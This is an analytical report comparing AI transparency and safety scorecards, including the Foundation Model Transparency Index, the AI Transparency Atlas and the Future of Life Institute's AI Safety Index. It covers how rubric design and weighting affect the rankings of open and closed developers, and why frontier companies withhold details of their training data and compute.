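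Some questions make sense only for a hosted service, which users reach through the developer's own computers. The 2023 indicators covered the share of applications in each market sector and whether users could appeal when the developer enforced its usage policy. OpenAI could have answered both, but the makers of BLOOMZ could not know who was running their model or for what, and they had no user accounts to suspend. Iyer (2024), in Tech Policy Press's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index: What Changed in 6 Months?*, reports that in the second edition too, open developers disclosed less than closed ones about the effects of their models after release.

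A designer can deal with indicators that don't apply to a release in at least three ways. Suppose that 20 of 100 indicators don't apply to a research release, and that its makers satisfy 40 of the other 80, while a closed company satisfies 48 of the full 100.

| Treatment of the 20 indicators | Research release | Closed company |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40/100 = 40% | 48% |
| Leave them out of the calculation | 40/80 = 50% | 48% |
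| Award the points if the makers explain why they don't apply | 60/100 = 60% | 48% |

The research release ranks lower under the first treatment and higher under the other two.

However, open weights don't always excuse a low score on these topics. DeepSeek runs its own app and API, so it could collect usage figures and report on misuse. It still scored zero in 2025 on usage data, the model's impact and monitoring after release. Leaving those indicators out because DeepSeek's weights are public would hide its failure to report this information about a service it operates.

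### Effort spent on answering

Writing a report that answers 100 questions takes work, and companies that wrote one in 2025 scored about twice as high on average as those that did not. They had four weeks, with up to two more on request. One company that declined said its team was too busy. According to Stanford CRFM, the share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, which probably helped lower the average score.

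The 2025 form also included an example of a satisfactory answer for every indicator. Wan and colleagues say that almost every answer from IBM, which scored 95, follows the format of these examples. IBM did disclose substantive information, such as a cost of $10 million for one of its models, with a breakdown. But a developer that published the same facts in a research paper would depend on a scorer to find them and match them to the right indicators.

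EleutherAI called the 2023 Index "mostly pay-to-win", because a large company could hire people to write a document for each item while a small research group could not. The 2025 results only partly support this. By the final scores, the six established technology companies averaged 41.0 and the seven start-ups 40.4. (The paper gives a wider gap, 46.4 to 35.6, but those averages do not match its final scores.) Writer and AI21 Labs, both far smaller than Google, scored well above it. Among companies, at least, willingness to do the work seems to matter more than size. A university group may lack both the staff to do the work and customers who want the answers.

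### Reweighting the 2025 Transparency Index

The 2025 Index gave DeepSeek 32 points and OpenAI 35, and the two companies earned most of their points on different topics. The table compares them on four topics about how they built the model and three about safety. Together these seven topics contain 47 of the 100 indicators.

| Topic | Indicators | DeepSeek | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | 12 | 17% (2 points) | 8% (1) |
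| Data properties | 5 | 20% (1) | 0% (0) |
| Computing power | 9 | 44% (4) | 0% (0) |
| Model information | 4 | 75% (3) | 0% (0) |
| Risks | 5 | 20% (1) | 60% (3) |
| Safeguards in the model | 5 | 20% (1) | 80% (4) |
| Monitoring after release | 7 | 0% (0) | 71% (5) |
| Total | 47 | 12 points | 13 points |

On the four building topics DeepSeek averages 39% and OpenAI 2%. On the three safety topics DeepSeek averages 13% and OpenAI 70%. Let w be the weight of the safety group, from 0 to 1, so that the building group has a weight of 1 − w. The combined scores are then

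DeepSeek: 39(1 − w) + 13w

OpenAI: 2(1 − w) + 70w

The scores are equal when DeepSeek's lead on the building topics matches OpenAI's lead on the safety topics:

37(1 − w) = 57w, so w = 37/94 ≈ 0.39

DeepSeek leads by 31 to 22 if the safety group has a weight of 0.3, but OpenAI leads by 36 to 26 if the two groups have equal weight. Neither choice is obviously wrong, since a researcher who wants to reproduce a training run might choose a low weight for safety, while a company deciding whether to give a model to its staff might choose a high one.

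The result also depends on how the designer calculates the averages. If every indicator counts equally, as in the actual Index, OpenAI leads by 13 points to 12. But the safety group then has 17 of the 47 indicators, a weight of 0.36, which is below the crossing point of 0.39, so by the formula above DeepSeek should lead.

The difference arises because the formula weights the topics within each group equally, whatever their size. DeepSeek's best topic, model information, has only 4 indicators but counts as much as data acquisition, which has 12. If the designer pools the indicators in each group instead, DeepSeek scores 10 of 30 for building and 2 of 17 for safety, while OpenAI scores 1 of 30 and 12 of 17. The order then changes at a safety weight of about 0.34. Between 0.34 and 0.39, which company ranks first depends on whether the designer averages by topic or by indicator, both of which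 are ordinary methods.

The same calculation for larger groups gives a less even picture.

| Companies | Building topics | Safety topics |
|---|---|---|
| All five open developers | 50.9% | 37.3% |
| All eight closed developers | 12.9% | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba | 35.8% | 9.9% |
| Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | 8.5% | 56.8% |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI overtake the three best-known open developers when the safety weight exceeds about 0.37. Reweighting has almost no effect on the order of open and closed developers as whole groups. The closed group scores far lower on the building topics and about the same on the safety topics, so it would match the open group only if the designer gave the building topics no weight.

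The tie on safety between the open and closed groups depends on a few unusual companies. IBM averages 93% on the safety topics and AI21 Labs 64%, which raises the open group's score, while xAI and Midjourney both score zero, which lowers the closed group's. Keeping weights closed is therefore not generally associated with good safety documentation. A rubric weighted towards safety would favour the frontier developers that publish a lot about safety, which are only some of the closed developers.

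### The AI Transparency Atlas

The AI Transparency Atlas, by Mamirov and colleagues, gives safety evaluation and critical risk a combined 45% of the weight in its rubric, and training data and its processing 13%. A program built on language models applied the rubric to 50 models.

The highest scores went mainly to large companies. xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta reached about 80%, while smaller providers ranged from about 40% to 65%. This looks like the reverse of the openness indexes, where research groups rank first. But the high scorers weren't all closed models, since Meta's Llama 4 has open weights.

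Most developers did badly on the heavily weighted safety items. Together, the 50 models lost 148 points for missing documentation on deceptive behaviour, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety. Each of these three items is worth four points, so if a model gets either all four or none, 37 models had no documentation on deceptive behaviour, 31 had none on hallucinations and 29 had none on child safety.

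According to the paper, vague statements score lower than full ones, but Mamirov and colleagues write on the Atlas website that a model gets full points if the information is present and zero if it is absent. The published section scores fit this all-or-nothing rule. If the program works that way, a sentence that mentions a hazard may earn as much as a chapter of test results.

### Why xAI scores so differently

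The website gives section scores for three models that the 2025 Transparency Index also covers. The totals below are weighted sums of these scores, and the last column shows the totals with all eight sections weighted equally.

| Model | Transparency Index 2025 | Atlas, published weights | Atlas, equal section weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 68.0 | 78.2 |
| Llama 4 | 31 | 77.5 | 85.4 |
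| Grok 3 | 14 | 75.5 | 75.5 |

Gemini 2.5 ranks first of the three in the Index but last in the Atlas. This is partly because the Atlas emphasises safety, and Gemini scores only 45% on critical risk and 44% on safety evaluation. With equal section weights, it would overtake Grok 3.

But weights cannot explain Grok 3's own score, which is 75.5 in both columns. Its lowest section score in the Atlas is 40%, so no set of section weights could bring its total near 14. Giving safety more weight in the Transparency Index would not raise xAI's score either, because Wan and colleagues gave the company zero on risks, model safeguards and monitoring after release.

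The Atlas requires less detail, which is part of the explanation. Grok 3 received 9 of 15 points (60%) for its data section. The section's three items are worth 7, 6 and 2 points, so under all-or-nothing scoring Grok 3 must have received the full 7 for its training dataset. In the Transparency Index, xAI earned none of the 17 points for data acquisition and data properties, many of which require named sources or actual figures. A general description of the training data could plausibly pass in the Atlas and fail in the Index.

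The gap on hazards is harder to explain this way. Grok 3 scores 100% for critical risk in the Atlas, which means the program found documentation on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, child safety and privacy. One of the Index's risk indicators requires only a list of the risks the developer considered. Nine of the 13 companies satisfied it, but xAI did not.

The two teams may have looked at different documents. Wan and colleagues accept only what a company has published on its own sites or on its pages on platforms like GitHub, to avoid relying on media reports. The Atlas program searches public sources more widely, and Mamirov and colleagues do not mention excluding third-party pages. They also ran Atlas after xAI had published a model card for Grok 4.1 in November 2025. A search for Grok 3 might have returned text about the newer model, which would count in Grok 3's favour if the language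 models did not separate the two.

Such mistakes are quite likely. The AI agent that Wan and colleagues used sometimes returned passages that looked relevant but weren't, and experts had to remove them. Mamirov and colleagues rely on a majority vote among three language models and report no comparison with human scorers. A vote corrects random errors, but it doesn't help much if all three models read the same misleading passage.

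A third rubric gives some reason to trust the lower score. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, ranked seven models on 21 metrics covering user documentation, risk and safety, technical transparency, and evaluation and impact. Llama 3.2 came first with 88.9 out of 100, and xAI's Grok-2 came last with 19.4. Grok-2 is older than Grok 3, so its score doesn't settle how well xAI documented the later model. Still, xAI looks like one of the best-documented developers in the Atlas, while the other two schemes put it at or near the bottom.

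Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the documents they reviewed, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. A scorer who runs an automated search for one fixed heading could therefore give a zero to a well-documented model whose makers chose another heading.

### EleutherAI's charge of bias against open releases

In October 2023, about a week after the first Transparency Index appeared, Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron argued in a critique published by EleutherAI that the Index was "systematically biased against openly released models". They said that the open models had scored higher despite this bias, which to them showed how large the real difference was. The usual complaint is the opposite, that documentation-based scores favour open research releases.

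Their main evidence was BLOOMZ, which had scored 53. They rescored it and arrived at 85. They gave several reasons:

- Over ten indicators did not apply to BLOOMZ or to any other research model under a permissive licence.
- At least seven points were missing because the Index team had not given credit for the model's licence, which sets out what users may and may not do.
- Some information that the Index team marked as missing, such as who owned the computers used for training, was in the BLOOMZ paper.
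- Public weights and access to the training data, which they considered the two most basic questions, were together worth only 3 points out of 100.

Inapplicable questions alone could not account for the increase. If BLOOMZ had failed ten indicators that did not apply to it, leaving them out would have given it 53 out of 90, or 59%. Most of the 32 extra points must therefore be ones that the Index team had refused. Some of these depend on facts that anyone can check, such as whether the paper names the owner of the computers, while others depend on judgement, such as whether a licence counts as a usage policy.

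The critics had an interest in the outcome. They acknowledged that they had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that had, and 3 of the model's 19 authors were from EleutherAI. They gave BLOOMZ a new total of 85 but didn't give new totals for the other nine models, although they said they had found errors in the scoring of other models too. BLOOMZ's 85 therefore can't fairly be compared with GPT-4's 48.

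The critics' own count changed as well. In the earlier version, which Lambert (2023) posted as *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, they gave BLOOMZ 87 and said the Index failed to distinguish between models with and without public weights. In the later version, they lowered the total to 85 and apologized for overlooking the point awarded for full access to the model. If people who knew BLOOMZ well could misread the rubric, an outside scorer could easily misread the documentation of a model they had never worked on.

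The dispute over points reflects a disagreement about what transparency means. The critics argued that the Index measured how well a company documents a commercial product. They said that researchers consider a release transparent if its data, weights and evaluation methods are public, and that GPT-4 deserved a zero by that standard. They estimated that a model whose makers concentrated on publishing these could score as low as 30 in the Index.

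They also denied that writing about possible harms makes a developer more transparent. A gun company, they said, does not become more transparent by handing out leaflets about firearm injuries. On this view, much of what earns points in the Atlas's safety sections, which carry 45% of its weight, is unrelated to transparency.

The argument works well against general warnings, which contain little information about a particular model, but less well against test results. If a company finds that its model helps people make a weapon and publishes the finding, outsiders learn something they may have had no other way to discover. A rubric that awards points only for specific results would avoid most of the problem, though checking results takes the scorer more time than looking for a heading.

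### Later changes to the Index

In the first edition from Stanford CRFM, the Index team said it would adjust the indicators as the field changed. It kept all 100 in 2024, but developers that wrote their own reports could now point to a licence or paper that a scorer might have overlooked. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave the top score of 85 to StarCoder, a research release. The critics had calculated the same score for BLOOMZ. A research release could therefore do very well on the original indicators if its developers responded to them.

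The larger changes came in 2025, after Lambert helped review the new indicators. Several of these changes match points in the critique, although Wan and colleagues don't say which, if any, were a response to it.

| Criticism of the 2023 Index | The 2025 Index |
|---|---|
| Separate indicators for limitations, trustworthiness and two kinds of harm counted similar things repeatedly | One set of risk indicators replaces them |
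| Developers that rent computers may not know their energy use | They can earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier |
| Vague descriptions earned points | Several indicators require specific information |
| Reproducible research counted for little | Claims of reproducibility require public code and prompts |
| Weights were worth one point | Still one point |
| Many questions assumed a hosted service | Many still do, including new ones on usage and enforcement |
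| Readers could not see how far scores changed after companies replied | The paper reports the average change, 9.71 points |

The stricter rules on reproducibility should help fully open models. Olmo 3's makers, for example, released their evaluation code, while only two of the 13 companies in 2025 published enough for others to repeat their capability tests. However, the team also added indicators about the companies themselves, such as their staff structure, product plans and oversight. These suit a business better than a research collaboration.

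The 2025 paper describes the Index as a measure of AI companies' transparency, which is close to what critics said it had always been. The Index excludes non-profit and academic developers, so it avoids unfairly judging university projects by their customer statistics.

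## Why do frontier developers publish less about how their models are built?

A rubric's design can widen or narrow the lead of open research releases in upstream disclosure, but much of that lead exists because their developers publish more. Frontier companies acknowledge that they withhold details of how their models are built, usually citing competition or security. Copyright lawsuits are probably another reason, especially for withholding details of training data, though companies rarely mention them.

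### Evidence of a real difference

A missed document or a question that doesn't fit the release can explain a developer's zero, but not when the company itself declines to answer. Wan and colleagues report that in the 2025 Transparency Index, Amazon acknowledged that it does not disclose the information for 33 of the 100 indicators. Google did the same for 30, and Anthropic called the information proprietary for 27. If none of these answers earned a point, they account for about half the points each company missed.

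The EU's training summaries offer another check, because every developer fills in the same form. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the public datasets section of Anthropic's summary 18% for completeness and notes that Anthropic named no dataset except Common Crawl. The whole summary scored 56% for transparency, compared with 93% for Apertus, whose makers filled in every field, according to AI Accountability Lab.

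These grades also depend on how well someone completed the form. The lab's first evaluation of a newer version, *Apertus v1.5*, gave its summary 54%, slightly below Claude Opus 5's score, and gave the section on scraped data only 2%. By December the grade had risen from C to B+. The project probably didn't become much more open in those months, so one poor grade is weak evidence of secrecy, much weaker than a company's statement that it is withholding something.

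OpenAI published the exact composition of GPT-3's training data but nothing comparable for GPT-4, according to Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024).

### The reasons companies give

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4" as its reasons for giving no details of the model's size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction or training method. It did not say which reason applied to which detail. It planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

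One section of the report shows how OpenAI published a result while hiding what went into it. Its researchers had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from much smaller training runs. They used the formula

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the smaller runs. OpenAI printed the formula and a graph, but not the constants, and it scaled the graph so that GPT-4's computing power equalled 1. Readers could see that the prediction was accurate without learning how much computing power GPT-4 had needed.

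Frontier developers give less explanation for withholding details in their recent reports. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the training data as a "proprietary mix", and the word "proprietary" is the only hint of a reason. OpenAI gives no reason in its one sentence on GPT-6 Astra's data.

Google gave the Index team a fuller explanation. It said that disclosing training data could invite sabotage, that disclosing computing power and architecture could reveal trade secrets and enable reverse engineering, and that the cost of development was confidential business information. It also said the industry had no standard way of reporting environmental impact.

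### Competition

Google argues that a figure for total computing power, combined with details of the architecture and data, would help competitors work out its methods. They could rearrange the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token to find the model's size:

N ≈ C / (6D)

Here N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, C is the number of training operations and D is the number of training tokens. If a company discloses that it used 10²⁶ operations and 30 trillion tokens, a competitor can estimate that N is about 560 billion. If the company instead gives the token count only as more than 10 trillion, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, the competitor can tell only that N is below about 1.7 trillion.

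Google's argument is therefore a reason not to publish every figure, but a weaker reason to withhold total training compute. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, notes that no developer of a leading model has published this figure, although companies must know it for regulatory reporting. Outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30. Ritchie wants the figure published so that the public can tell whether AI is improving mainly through larger training runs or through better methods. Competitors would learn the same thing about each company, so publishing it has some disadvantage for developers.

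Companies do not consistently keep these details secret. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in the 2024 Index but named nobody in 2025. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, it said it had trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. It had withheld hardware details for GPT-4. The new figure makes the company look formidable without revealing the total compute, which also depends on how long the chips ran.

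Competition is a more convincing reason for secrecy about data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* notes that deals for exclusive access to data are beginning to appear, and argues that more openness could help new companies enter the market, which established companies have little reason to want. A company that discloses alone also helps its rivals and learns nothing from them in return. Bommasani and colleagues judged in 2023 that disclosing data and computing power should be commercially feasible if companies acted together, through industry standards or regulation.

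### Copyright

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors over pirated copies of their books. Wan and colleagues think such cases discourage companies from describing their data. A list of sources could be used as evidence in later lawsuits. According to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), commenters told the US Copyright Office that training datasets commonly include pirated works or works taken from behind paywalls.

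Secrecy can also prevent a lawsuit from starting. In a survey for the British government, 22% of artists said developers had used their work for AI training, and 63% didn't know. UK law does not require developers to publish which copyrighted works they used, so an artist may be unable to support a claim without first going to court or a regulator.

The evidence that copyright concerns motivate companies is indirect, since they have little to gain from admitting it. Copyright also can't explain everything they withhold. It gives a company a reason to hide its data but hardly any reason to hide its computing power, yet Anthropic and OpenAI earned none of the Index's nine points for computing power. The copyright explanation fits DeepSeek better, because its V4 report describes the training methods in detail and names no dataset. But a company that saw its data as its main advantage over competitors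 would do the same.

In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab found that none of the training summaries mentioned the data sources involved in current lawsuits over AI training. One would expect this from companies worried about liability, but the summaries were vague about most other sources too, so they don't settle the question either.

Fear of lawsuits may explain secrecy, but it is a poor justification, because secrecy keeps information from the people who may have a claim. Companies can fairly reply that the law is unsettled, and that the first to publish its data sources could face lawsuits that equally exposed rivals avoid. That is a good argument for making every developer disclose, but the information is still just as important to an author.

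### Security and misuse

The sabotage Google worries about is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material where a developer is likely to collect it. Naming a small website that a company plans to crawl again could plausibly create this risk. The concern is less convincing for Common Crawl, which OpenAI and Anthropic already name. It is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how many languages the data covers or what the company pays its data workers.

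Publishing detailed training methods could do more harm when the model is more capable. If a model can help someone make a weapon, a full account of how the model was built could help others produce a similar one without safeguards. This concern applies much more to Claude Mythos 5.1 than to Olmo 3. It also fades as technology advances. Someone who wants a model as capable as GPT-4 no longer needs OpenAI's 2023 methods, because they can download DeepSeek-V4.

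*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) acknowledges that transparency can conflict with security and trade secrets, but argues that well-chosen disclosures do little harm to either. The Index supports this in one sensitive area, the protection of models from theft. Eight of the 13 companies described their protections in enough detail to earn the point. They included Anthropic and Google, which Wan and colleagues say had cited security as a reason for withholding information on other indicators.

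Secrecy about training data can make a model's safety harder to judge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers can filter training data to stop a model from learning about biological threats or learning to generate child sexual abuse material. Outsiders who know nothing about the data can't assess how well a developer has done this. A developer could describe its filters and what they removed without naming websites that an attacker might target.

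### Contracts with suppliers

A company that licenses data or rents computers may have promised to keep the terms confidential. The Transparency Index already allows for this. So does the EU template, which requires less detail about licensed data, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

Only IBM named its licensed data sources in the Index, although journalists have reported widely on data-licensing deals. OpenAI says in its training summary that its partnerships may give it access to archives and metadata, but it doesn't name a partner. Developers help write their licensing contracts and could ask for permission to name the supplier.

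Contracts with data suppliers also don't justify vagueness about a company's own work. The summary for Claude Opus 5 should name the website domains crawled, but Anthropic (2026) gave types of content instead, such as technical documentation. Anthropic also didn't list the models that generated its synthetic data, whereas OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra.

### Why research groups publish more

For a research group, a dataset can be a finished product. The Allen Institute for AI released the post-training data for Olmo 3 as a named dataset, Dolci, which other researchers can use and cite. Artificial Analysis links the openness of the Olmo models to the institute's mission of "truly open" research. Researchers also earn credit for results that others can reproduce, and reproducing them is difficult without the data and code.

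Public projects have a further reason to publish, because their funders often expect researchers to share their results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes how a Swiss public consortium trained a national model, Apertus, on public supercomputers, then released the weights, data and training code. It is unclear how far funders' conditions shaped Apertus. The consortium also reduced its legal risk by using only publicly available data and leaving out documents whose owners had opted out of AI crawling.

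BigScience and the Allen Institute also give up less by publishing than frontier developers would. BigScience had no paid product that depended on keeping BLOOM's training methods secret. If a competitor copies Olmo 3, the Allen Institute loses little revenue and may count the copy as a success. Their openness is useful to others, but it doesn't show that they would publish as much if they had OpenAI's business.

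Some companies have commercial reasons to be open. Nvidia has released training datasets and tools along with its Nemotron models. It sells the chips that other developers need, so it may profit when more of them train models.

### IBM, Writer and the open-weight companies

Wan and colleagues conclude that "organizational choice" is a core factor in how much companies disclose, since current conditions neither force nor prevent disclosure. In the 2025 Index, IBM earned all 34 upstream points, and Writer, whose model is closed, earned all nine points for disclosures about computing power.

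However, IBM and Writer face different incentives from OpenAI. They sell mainly to businesses, and IBM advertises its Granite models by contrasting them with "models trained on pirated data". Disclosure helps it sell the product. They may also have less to lose. IBM put the total cost of an 8-billion-parameter Granite model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. Writer put its cost at $7–8 million. At the rental price of $2 per chip per hour that Olmo 3's makers used, 100,000 chips would cost

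100,000 × 24 × $2 = $4.8 million per day.

Two days of training on the scale of GPT-6 Astra would therefore cost about as much as Granite's entire training run. A competitor that learned OpenAI's methods could save far more than one that learned IBM's.

Companies in similar positions also tend to disclose similar amounts. On the 26 indicators for data acquisition, data properties and computing power, the five Frontier Model Forum members in the Index each earned between 1 and 7 points, while Writer earned 18 and IBM earned all 26.

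But smaller models and business customers don't always lead to openness, so companies with modest costs evidently have some choice about what they publish. Amazon also sells mainly to businesses, and it earned only 3 of the 26 points. Mistral and Midjourney are far smaller than Google, and neither earned any upstream points. AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used to train its earlier model, but stopped in 2025 while still selling to businesses.

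DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their models' weights but earned 7 and 4 of the 26 points, close to Google's 5. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. A company may gain users by releasing weights, but releasing training data could help competitors rebuild the model and help copyright holders sue.

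### What a fair score should excuse

A score meant to measure transparency should reflect everything a developer leaves out, because readers lack that information even when the developer has a good reason to withhold it. If people also use the score to judge how responsibly developers behave, some omissions should be excused. The fairest way to do this is to exclude those items from that judgement without awarding points for them.

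| Information withheld | Best reason for withholding it | Excuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed training methods for a model with dangerous capabilities | Misuse and trade secrets | Yes, if independent experts can inspect them |
| Small websites the company will crawl again | Data poisoning | Yes, but not for large, well-known sources |
| Prices and terms of licensed data | Contracts | Yes, if the developer says a contract forbids disclosure |
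| Total computing power | Trade secrets | No, because the total alone reveals little |
| Energy use | No standard way to report it | No, because a developer can explain its method |
| Languages in the data and pay of data workers | Some commercial value | No |
| Use of copyrighted or pirated works | Legal liability | No |

Some of these judgements are debatable, particularly the one on computing power, since competitors can learn something even from a total. But IBM and Writer both disclosed their training compute and energy use, so publishing the figures is at least practical.

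A developer should have to give a specific reason for each item it withholds. Google mostly did this in the Index, while Anthropic repeated one sentence about competitive advantage and intellectual property for all 27 of its proprietary indicators. If a scorer accepted that sentence and dropped those indicators, Anthropic's score would rise from 46 out of 100 to 46 out of 73, or 63%, without any new disclosure.

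## Do scorecards of safety practice reverse the ranking?

Safety-practice scorecards put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at or near the top. This only partly reverses the ranking, because all three also scored higher than the best-known open-weight developers in the 2025 Transparency Index. The clearest reversal is IBM, which came first in the Transparency Index but ranks below all three in the one safety scorecard that includes it. None of the safety scorecards covers a university or non-profit developer, so the comparison does not extend to research models such as Olmo and BLOOM.

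### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has published four editions of its index since November 2024. The latest, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and access for outside testers (6 indicators)
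- current harms, including safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents and military use (9)
- safety frameworks, the policies in which companies say how they will manage severe risks (4)
- existential safety, meaning plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities (4)
- governance and accountability, mostly company structure and whistleblowing (4)
- information sharing, including voluntary commitments, incident reports and lobbying (10)

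The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. They had a written standard for each letter but decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0.

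| Company | Flagship weights | Summer 2026 | Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | 2.66 (C+) | C+ |
| OpenAI | Closed | 2.28 (C) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Closed | 2.01 (C) | C |
| Meta | Closed | 1.32 (D+) | D |
| Z.ai | Open | 0.88 (D−) | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Closed | 0.87 (D−) | D− |
| xAI | Closed | 0.65 (F) | D |
| DeepSeek | Open | 0.47 (F) | D |
| Mistral | Open | 0.33 (F) | Not graded |

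The three companies with open flagship models averaged 0.56, while the six with closed ones averaged 1.63. But Z.ai, a Chinese developer that releases its weights, scored higher than xAI and the same as Alibaba Cloud, both of which keep their flagship models closed.

Meta did better with a closed flagship model than with an open one, but closing the model may not be the reason. In the 2024 edition, when its flagship was the open-weight Llama, Meta failed while Anthropic got a C, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *“Future of Life Institute” AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Meta has since risen to fourth place, and its current flagship, Muse Spark, is closed. The reviewers credited other changes, including a more detailed safety framework and rewards for people who report catastrophic flaws.

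The leaders' grades are high only by comparison. The best grade for existential safety was a D+. None of the nine companies had tested the flagship models in the index with a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on whether a model makes people better at causing harm.

### Ratings of safety frameworks

The four indicators for safety frameworks come from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They cover whether a company identifies risks systematically, sets measurable thresholds for action, has measures to reduce the risks, and makes someone responsible for them. In its own 2025 ratings, SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and judged none of them better than "weak".

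SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said Google did some good safety research but scored low because its policies contained few firm commitments. Meta scored slightly higher than Google while still releasing Llama's weights, so open release did not put a company at the bottom of this ranking.

In 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers used SaferAI's criteria but gave their own grades. Anthropic got a B− for its framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The other four companies had published no framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still got a D−, partly for having dedicated safety teams, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers also criticized the four leading companies for weakening earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

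Few developers have a safety framework to grade. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published one, all of them companies. The list predates Anthropic's current policy, so it may omit recent additions.

Six of the 13 companies in the 2025 Transparency Index are on METR's list: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They averaged 34.3 points in the index, while the other seven, which include the top three (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs), averaged 46.1. A scorecard based on frontier safety frameworks would therefore move the most transparent companies towards the bottom.

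It isn't clear that all three need such a framework, which is meant for models that could cause severe harm. IBM and Writer build much smaller models than OpenAI does. But IBM signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, where companies pledged to develop such frameworks.

### The White House commitments

Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, on matters such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), security and public reporting. Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks whether the companies kept their word. It divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looks for evidence only in documents that each company itself had published by the end of 2024.

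In the final scores, the companies satisfied about 53% of the indicators. Two of the researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 marks, or 75.6%. Their agreement was only about halfway between the level expected by chance and perfect agreement, compared with about three quarters of the way for the Transparency Index's scorers. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments, such as a promise to work on "protecting children".

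OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta both scored 66.7% and IBM 53.3%, while Apple came last with 13.3%. The top six companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten. Membership helped a company satisfy one indicator, on sharing information about risks, but that is worth only 3.3 percentage points.

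The commitment on watermarking covers audio and images, and Wang and colleagues gave full marks to companies that make neither kind of model. They were stricter about protecting model weights from theft. By the paper's main count, 11 companies got zero on this commitment, including some that hardly develop models. The average score for it is 17% in the abstract but 23% in the results table, because Palantir has a zero in one count and full marks in the other.

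### Companies on both kinds of list

Eight companies appear in both the 2025 Transparency Index and the 2026 AI Safety Index. The table ranks them from 1 to 8 on each index, leaving out companies that appear in only one.

| Company | Transparency Index rank (score) | AI Safety Index rank (score) | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 (46) | 1 (2.66) | 0 |
| Google | 2 (41) | 3 (2.01) | −1 |
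| OpenAI | 3 (35) | 2 (2.28) | +1 |
| DeepSeek | 4 (32) | 7 (0.47) | −3 |
| Meta | 5 (31) | 4 (1.32) | +1 |
| Alibaba | 6 (26) | 5 (0.87) | +1 |
| Mistral | 7 (18) | 8 (0.33) | −1 |
| xAI | 8 (14) | 6 (0.65) | +2 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, from 1 for the same order to −1 for exactly the opposite order:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a company's two ranks and n is the number of companies. The squared differences add up to 18, so

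ρ = 1 − (6 × 18) / (8 × 63) ≈ 0.79.

The Transparency Index and the AI Safety Index rank developers very similarly, with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the top three places in both. DeepSeek is the only popular open-weight developer that ranks clearly lower in the AI Safety Index. Meta and Alibaba each rank one place higher there, but their flagship models were open when the Transparency Index scored them and closed when the AI Safety Index did, so they are poor tests of how open developers fare.

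Part of the similarity arises because the AI Safety Index gives credit for disclosure, with ten indicators on information sharing. But this explains little of the order. Ranking the nine companies by their average letter grade in the other five domains changes the order only by moving Alibaba Cloud above Z.ai, which had led it by 0.01.

Frontier developers look much better in the AI Safety Index mainly because of which companies it covers. The institute chose companies largely by how capable their models were on a public leaderboard, and it did not grade IBM, Writer or AI21 Labs. Without those three, Anthropic would have come first in the Transparency Index as well.

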